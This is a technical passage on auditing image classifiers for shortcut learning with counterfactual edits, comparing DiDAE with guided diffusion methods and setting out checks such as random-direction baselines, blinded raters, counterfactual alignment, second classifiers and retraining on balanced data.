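More recent tests use diffusion autoencoders. Bender and Morik compared their method, DiDAE, which uses a fixed list of directions, with four guided methods that edit each image separately: DiME, ACE, FastDiME and SCE. The directions came from the embeddings of a frozen image encoder, and DiDAE edits one component of the embedding at a time.

One task was to judge the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut. The other was the blond-hair task described earlier, with gender as the shortcut. In both tasks, the shortcut matched the label 98% of the time.

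For the squares, Bender and Morik tried two lists of directions. The unsupervised list came from singular value decomposition (SVD), which amounts to PCA on the embeddings. The other came from Procrustes alignment, which used labels to align the components with known attributes. For the faces they used only label-aligned directions, so they tested unsupervised ones only on the squares.

Besides the stricter flip rate described earlier, which a second classifier has to confirm, they measured how useful the edits were for repairing the classifier:

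1. Edit the training images so that the classifier's prediction should flip.
2. Check whether each edit changed the attribute that defines the class, such as the brightness of the square.
3. If it didn't, add the edited image to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and measure its accuracy on balanced test images.

The "gain" is the share of the gap to 100% accuracy that retraining closes. For the squares, retraining with DiDAE's edits raised accuracy from 51.1% to 91.9%, a gain of about 83%. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 classifiers trained from scratch.

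| Method | Squares: strict flip rate | Squares: gain | Squares: edits per second | Blond hair: strict flip rate | Blond hair: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 26.5 | 19.9 |
| FastDiME | 6.5 | 8.8 | 2.95 | 12.0 | −5.6 |
| SCE | 36.0 | 88.8 | 0.02 | 92.0 | 23.4 |
| DiDAE, label-aligned | 17.5 | 82.6 | 64 | 42.0 | 20.4 |
| DiDAE, SVD | 17.5 | 75.7 | 64 | – | – |

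SCE, a guided method, did best on both tasks, but it is slow. Making 1,000 edits of the squares would take SCE about 14 hours and DiDAE about 16 seconds. Counting only edits that pass the stricter test, DiDAE still produces roughly 1,500 times as many per second.

Bender and Morik also tested linear classifiers that use the frozen encoder's embeddings. SCE can't explain these classifiers because it requires retraining the network from random weights. For the squares, the gain was 74.4 with the SVD directions and 70.4 with the label-aligned ones, while the three remaining guided methods produced no gain. For blond hair, the gain was 38.5 with DiDAE and 31.5 with ACE, the best of the guided methods.

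Unsupervised directions did almost as well as labelled ones and better than most guided searches, but the encoder for the squares gave them an advantage that most encoders wouldn't. Bender and Morik had trained it to predict the four numbers that determine each image: the square's two coordinates, its brightness and the brightness of the background. SVD therefore started from a space that already represented the factors it was meant to find.

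Even in this space, the first component was the brightness of the square. The second and third components mixed the two coordinates, which fits the conditions Leemann and colleagues gave for PCA, since PCA can't separate attributes that vary equally. The planted shortcut, the background, came fourth, so an auditor who kept three components would have missed it.

The "unsupervised" edits also depended partly on the classifier. SVD supplied the directions, but a linear approximation of the classifier determined how far to move each image. The test therefore compares two methods that both use the classifier, one restricted to a fixed list of directions and the other free to optimise.

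### The rerun of October 2026

In an extended version of the work, Bender and colleagues changed how DiDAE sets the step. DiDAE now moves a component to its highest or lowest value in a set of validation images, and the classifier determines only which of the two. This makes the method closer to scoring an existing direction with a step taken from the data.

They also reran the guided methods on the squares, this time with four random seeds, and the results changed a lot. DiME's gain went from 0 to 69.1 and FastDiME's from 8.8 to 66.3. SCE's strict flip rate rose from 36.0% to 92.1%. ACE's gain averaged 38.8 with a standard deviation of 38.8, which would result if two of the four runs gained nothing and the other two gained about 78.

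The January figures are therefore weak evidence that guided methods can't find a shortcut in the background. DiME's strict flip rate was still only 8.0% in the rerun, so a method can apparently repair a classifier even when few of its edits pass that test. A gain shows that some of the edits were useful for retraining, but a person looking at them might not have named the background.

The rerun added a method that is closer to a shared guided direction. It uses an ordinary diffusion autoencoder and moves each image's code straight across the classifier's decision boundary. On the squares, its strict flip rate and gain were both zero with every seed. Bender and colleagues note that edits of this kind are often either too weak to see or change several attributes together. Since no flips succeeded, weakness seems the likelier reason here, and a longer step might have given a different result.

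### Ranking a dictionary against a known shortcut

The tests above measure individual edits. The extended version of DiDAE also includes the ranking that picked out the receding railway track from a public dictionary of 6,144 directions.

Generating edits along all of them would be slow, so the procedure first narrows the list. Let aᵢ be the coefficients of image i in the dictionary and yᵢ the difference between the classifier's scores for the two classes. The procedure chooses weights β and a constant c to minimise

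(1/N) Σᵢ (βᵀaᵢ + c − yᵢ)² + λ Σₖ |βₖ|.

The second term, a lasso penalty, sets most weights to exactly zero, and only directions with non-zero weights remain as candidates. The procedure then edits images along each candidate and counts a flip if the real classifier's prediction changes and the encoder's output shows that the intended component moved. Directions with more counted flips rank higher.

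When two directions have nearly the same coefficients across the images, a lasso often keeps one and drops the other. If a shortcut and a legitimate cue usually occur together, the lasso step could therefore drop the shortcut before the procedure generates any edits.

To make a classifier rely on jets of water when distinguishing fireboats from lifeboats, Bender and colleagues selected its training images using the dictionary's own water-jet direction. They say that recovering this direction is a check of the ranking, not a discovery. The check is easy because the dictionary was certain to contain a direction that matched the bias exactly.

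The classifier of freight and passenger cars is in some ways a better test, although nobody planted a bias in it. Researchers had already reported that ImageNet classifiers associate graffiti with freight cars, so there was independent evidence of the bias, and the dictionary had no special connection to it. Graffiti ranked near the top, alongside the receding track.

Retraining on edits of the track direction then raised average accuracy across the groups from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is a small improvement on an already accurate classifier, and the paper's first author decided which directions were spurious. The ranking tests also didn't include a guided search, so they don't show whether optimising a direction would have found the graffiti or the track sooner.

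## Checking that the classifier relies on the attribute found

An ordinary audit has no planted bias to check against, so the auditor has to test any attribute the search suggests before reporting it. One edit that Atad and colleagues found with EigenFind shows why. It adds a pacemaker to a chest X-ray that the classifier had classified as healthy, and its output changes to cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart.

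The classifier may be using the pacemaker as a sign of heart disease. The edit may also have widened the heart a little, and the classifier may have responded only to that, to a pattern too faint to see, or to almost any change of that size. The table lists checks that can distinguish these explanations, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What it rules out | Pacemaker case |
|---|---|---|
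| Random directions with equal image change | The classifier reacts to any change of this size | Not reported |
| New images and new starting points | The result is due to chance or to one lucky run | 600 X-rays in the search, no repeat reported |
| People who don't know the hypothesis | The auditor sees what they expect to see | Radiologists looked for signs they had listed beforehand |
| Separate attribute classifiers | Another attribute caused the change | Radiologists recorded other signs, but nobody measured them |
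| A second classifier | The edit is adversarial | Not reported |
| Real images | The effect exists only in generated images | Not reported |
| Retraining on balanced data | The response doesn't come from a correlation in the training data | Not reported |

The pacemaker edit made a recognisable object appear and flipped the prediction, so it is a good hypothesis to test that the classifier relies on pacemakers.

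The usual scores for counterfactual images wouldn't show whether the pacemaker caused the prediction to flip. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), for example, reports how often edits flip the prediction, how similar the edited images are to the originals and how realistic they look. An edit that adds a pacemaker and widens the heart could score well on all three. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, eye specialists could hardly tell edited retinal images from real ones, but a realistic edit can still change several attributes at once.

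### Random directions and new images

Classifiers can behave unpredictably on images unlike their training data, as the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* warns, so a large enough edit in any direction may change the output. To test for this, the auditor can draw 199 random directions and adjust the step along each one until the average image change, measured with LPIPS, equals that of the direction found. If k of the random directions move the average logit at least as far, then

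p = (k + 1)/200

is the probability of so high a rank if the direction found were just another random one. With k = 0, p is 0.005.

If the auditor picked the direction with the largest effect on the classifier from 200 unsupervised ones, the fair comparison is with the largest effect among 200 random directions. By chance alone, the largest of 200 normally distributed effects is on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

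A direction found by guided search easily beats random directions at changing the classifier's logit. Along random unit directions in a 512-dimensional W, the average logit change per unit has a standard deviation of ‖ḡ‖/√512, where ḡ is the average latent gradient. Along ḡ itself, the average change per unit is ‖ḡ‖, or about 23 standard deviations, even for an untrained classifier. Beating random directions is therefore weak evidence for a guided direction, although failing to beat them on new images is a bad sign.

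The new images should show people who aren't in the first set, so no patient should have X-rays in both. The auditor should also repeat the search from other starting points.

### Naming the attribute without knowing the hypothesis

A person who expects to see eyeglasses may find them in an ambiguous traversal. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) took more care over this than most in its audit of five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two from smartphone apps. For each photograph, a generator trained with the classifier produced one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these randomised, blinded pairs and recorded every attribute that differed.

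Comparing two edited versions, instead of one edited version and the original, guards against changes that the generator always makes. If the generator smooths the skin in every image, both versions will have smooth skin and the dermatologists won't record that as a difference.

Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and dermatologists use it too. The dermatologists also recorded differences in the texture of the surrounding skin and in colour balance, which could be shortcuts.

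DeGrave and colleagues assigned an attribute to one side if it was stronger on that side in at least twice as many pairs as on the other. This rule is unreliable for rare attributes. If an attribute differs in only 12 pairs and has no tendency either way, chance produces a split of 8 to 4 or wider 39% of the time. With 60 pairs, chance produces a split of at least two to one about 1% of the time.

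The number of times people record an attribute also doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on it. DeGrave and colleagues expect the count to depend on how many images the attribute applies to, what the generator tends to draw and how easily the evaluators notice the attribute. A subtle change with a large effect on the classifier could rank low. Mixing in edits along random directions would help show how often people name the same attribute when there is nothing to find.

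Open discussion is better for suggesting explanations than for testing them. Lang and colleagues had an expert panel discuss each attribute. They describe the results as hypotheses and say their method wasn't designed to establish causes.

### Counterfactual alignment

Once people have named an attribute, the auditor needs to know what else changed. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, run the edited images through other classifiers, each trained to recognise one attribute. Their procedure is:

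1. Encode an image as a latent code z₀.
2. Move the code against the gradient of the audited classifier f, to z₀ − λ∂f/∂z.
3. Increase λ until the classifier's output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again.
4. Run the audited classifier and an attribute classifier h on the unedited reconstruction x₀ and on the edited image x₁.
5. Compute the relative change, R = [h(x₁) − h(x₀)] / [f(x₁) − f(x₀)].

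If R is 1, the attribute score fell as much as the audited classifier's output. If R is 0, the attribute score didn't change, and if R is negative, the score rose. Cohen and colleagues preferred R to a correlation because two outputs can be highly correlated even when one barely changes. An auditor who already has an edit from another search can skip steps 2 and 3.

They applied the method to face classifiers, with 400 images per class. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both the labels and the classifiers' predictions, but R was low, so the edits for one hardly affected the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" had a high R but were only weakly correlated in the labels, so dataset statistics would not have revealed this relationship.

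To check the method, they planted a bias by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to that of a smile classifier. In their example image, R for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, but eyebrows accounted for only 29% of the response. For each unit that the combined output fell, the eyebrow score fell by 0.97, which contributed 0.3 × 0.97, or 0.29, and the smile classifier supplied the rest. R measures how much an attribute changed, so to find out how much the classifier relies on it, the auditor has to change that attribute alone.

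The test was also fairly easy, because the classifier that detected the eyebrows was the one Cohen and colleagues had added. Their face classifiers also all shared every layer except the last, so an adversarial pattern that disturbs the shared layers could change many attribute scores at once. Some of the alignment may therefore not reflect visible changes.

Cohen and colleagues note that an attribute classifier can itself rely on shortcuts. If an eyeglasses classifier partly relies on grey hair, an edit that greys the hair will appear to add eyeglasses. They suggest using several classifiers for each attribute, trained on different datasets.

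Bender and colleagues include a similar check in their 2026 ranking by re-encoding each edited image to see whether the intended component moved. For the fireboat classifier, a linear approximation predicted 444 flips along the water-jet direction. The real classifier flipped on 109 of the edited images, and in 92 of those the water-jet component had moved as intended. Another direction, automatically named "hertfordshire", would have ranked second by predicted flips, with 309, but only 4 of its edited images passed both tests.

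### Testing the edit on a second classifier

Bender and colleagues (2025) checked for adversarial edits by training a second network, starting from different random weights, to imitate the audited classifier. They then counted how many of the edits that flipped the classifier's prediction also flipped the second network's. The table gives their results for two smile classifiers, one trained on photographs in which a copyright tag was correlated with smiling.

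| Method | No tag: flipped | No tag: carried over | Tag: flipped | Tag: carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 100.0% | 78.0% | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

DiME's edits looked sound on the first classifier, but on the second only about 11% of all images had a flip that carried over. An auditor therefore can't rely on a method's record with other classifiers. SCE's perfect score also calls for some caution. SCE searches with the gradients of a network trained to imitate the audited classifier, which may partly explain why its edits carry over to a second imitation.

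The result depends heavily on the choice of second classifier. Suppose the auditor tests the pacemaker edit on a classifier from another hospital, where pacemakers were equally common among patients with and without enlarged hearts. That classifier would not have learned to use pacemakers, so its output won't change, and the auditor might dismiss a real shortcut as adversarial. A classifier trained to imitate the audited one avoids most of this problem because it should copy the shortcut too. It may still miss a rare shortcut if few of its training images show the attribute.

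If an edit changes the first classifier's output but not the second's, the auditor should check whether people and a separate pacemaker detector can find the pacemaker. If they can, the two classifiers may use different cues. If nobody can see a change, the edit is probably adversarial.

The test can also pass a bad edit. Bender and colleagues point out that their non-adversarial flip rate can't detect an adversarial pattern that works on every classifier trained on the same data. In 16 randomly chosen face photographs, they found SCE often flipped the prediction with masks and textures that don't look like part of a normal face, even though its flips usually carried over to another classifier. Looking at a random sample of edits, including the failures, is an easy way to notice this.

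### Confirmation on real images

All the checks so far use generated images. The auditor could check the pacemaker finding without a generator by pairing real X-rays with and without pacemakers and averaging the difference in the "cardiomegaly" logit. The patients in each pair should match in heart size, age, sex and type of X-ray machine. Heart size matters most, because pacemaker patients often have enlarged hearts, so even a classifier that only measured the heart would give them higher scores.

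Matching works only for attributes that somebody has recorded. An auditor can instead paint the pacemaker out of real X-rays. If the logit falls, and painting over a patch of the same size elsewhere does not lower it, the classifier is probably using the pacemaker. Some attributes are even simpler to edit. To test whether a classifier responds to dark X-rays, the auditor can darken real ones.

Checking real data can also correct a plausible explanation of what a classifier relies on. Lang and colleagues audited a classifier that predicted poor blood-sugar control from photographs of the eye. A thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring that becomes more common with age, lowered the predicted probability, even though blood sugar tends to rise with age. After examining the dataset more closely, the study's panel suspected that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving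 older patients who were unusually healthy. If that is right, the classifier learned a pattern that may not hold in another clinic.

Sometimes there are too few real images for a useful comparison. The search had suggested that the freight-car classifier uses railway tracks as a shortcut. The classifier misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars shown with tracks. With so few errors, accuracy on these photographs cannot confirm or refute the shortcut. Comparing logits on the same photographs would be more informative, because a logit can change without causing an error.

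### Retraining on balanced data

If a correlation in the training data caused the shortcut, removing that correlation should weaken the shortcut. For pacemakers, the auditor would choose training images so that pacemakers are equally common among patients with and without enlarged hearts, retrain the classifier and repeat the edits. The auditor would also retrain a second classifier on an unbalanced sample of the same size, to measure how much the response changes from retraining on less data alone.

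This check could also distinguish between the two main explanations of the pacemaker edit. If the classifier had been using the pacemaker, its response to the edit should shrink after balancing. If the edit worked by widening the heart, the response should stay about the same, because heart size is still a valid sign of cardiomegaly.

Cohen and colleagues made a similar comparison with bird photographs, in which waterbirds usually appeared against water and land birds against land. They compared an ordinary classifier with one trained by GroupDRO, which reduces the error on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. With GroupDRO, the relative change fell from 0.35 to 0.25 for a water classifier and moved from −0.36 to −0.22 for a land classifier. The bird classifier's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, rose from 0.69 to 0.92. Another method, Just Train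 Twice, gave a relative change of 0.42 for water and an AUC of 0.65, so in this test it seems to have made the classifier rely slightly more on the background.

The value of 0.25 that remained after GroupDRO doesn't necessarily mean the classifier still used the background. Cohen and colleagues trained the water and land classifiers on the same bird photographs, so those classifiers may have learned to recognise the birds.

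Bender and colleagues retrained their fireboat classifier on edited images instead of rebalancing the data. Its accuracy rose from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with a water jet and from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without one. Most of the improvement was on images without a jet, where relying on the jet would cause errors. This is stronger evidence that the classifier had relied on the jet than a rise in overall accuracy would be.

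Deleting the direction from the classifier's input features is quicker than retraining on edited images, but less reliable. On the task with bright and dark squares, deletion closed 53.4% of the gap to perfect accuracy, while retraining closed 84.7%. Bender and colleagues say this is because the encoder represents the same attribute along several directions, so a classifier can keep using the attribute after one of them is deleted.

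### What a null result means

Suppose the auditor expects a perceived-age classifier to use eyeglasses, but the search doesn't return them. The attribute may be missing from the generator, from the candidate directions or from the cues that the classifier uses. The auditor can test these possibilities in turn:

1. **The generator.** Reconstruct photographs of people with eyeglasses. If the eyeglasses disappear or the classifier's score changes a lot, the generator can't represent the attribute well enough.
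2. **The candidates.** If the reconstructions are good, use labelled examples to fit a direction for eyeglasses. If moving along it changes the classifier's output and nothing else visible, the search missed a real cue.
3. **The classifier.** If the edit clearly adds eyeglasses and the logit doesn't change, the classifier probably doesn't use them. An average change of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05 makes an average effect above about 0.12 unlikely, although effects in opposite directions could still cancel out.

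Generators often cause problems at the first step. In the bird experiment, Cohen and colleagues used a generator trained on a broad collection of photographs, and it had difficulty changing the birds' features. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, argue more generally that methods built on separate encoders and generators neglect the classifier's own feature space. Their method instead edits the classifier's features and trains a network to turn these back into images. This may help with cues that an ordinary generator leaves out, but only if the network can reproduce them.

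A classifier can also rely on an attribute even when changing that attribute doesn't change its prediction. Suppose a classifier adds 3 to its "blond" logit for blond hair and 3 for a face perceived as female, and subtracts 3 for dark hair and 3 for a face perceived as male. A blond woman then scores 6. Darkening her hair lowers the score to 0, which is on the decision boundary, so the prediction may not flip. Bender and colleagues saw this with their blond-hair classifier, whose prediction often stayed the same after edits that clearly changed the hair. An auditor who counted only flips could miss an attribute even though changing it lowered the logit by 6.

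The auditor can measure how sensitive the whole procedure is by running it on a classifier whose reliance on each attribute is already known. Alipour and colleagues did this with a logistic regression that predicted attractiveness from six attributes, and their scores broadly agreed with its coefficients. But the regression took its inputs from the same attribute classifier that had guided the edits, so the test couldn't reveal errors in that classifier.

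An auditor can easily adapt Cohen and colleagues' method of planting a bias to test how strong a reliance must be for the search to find it. The auditor adds a small multiple of an eyeglasses classifier's output to the perceived-age classifier's output and runs the search again. If the search finds eyeglasses when the multiple is 0.3 but not when it is 0.1, then its failure to find them in the original classifier is evidence only against a fairly strong reliance on eyeglasses.
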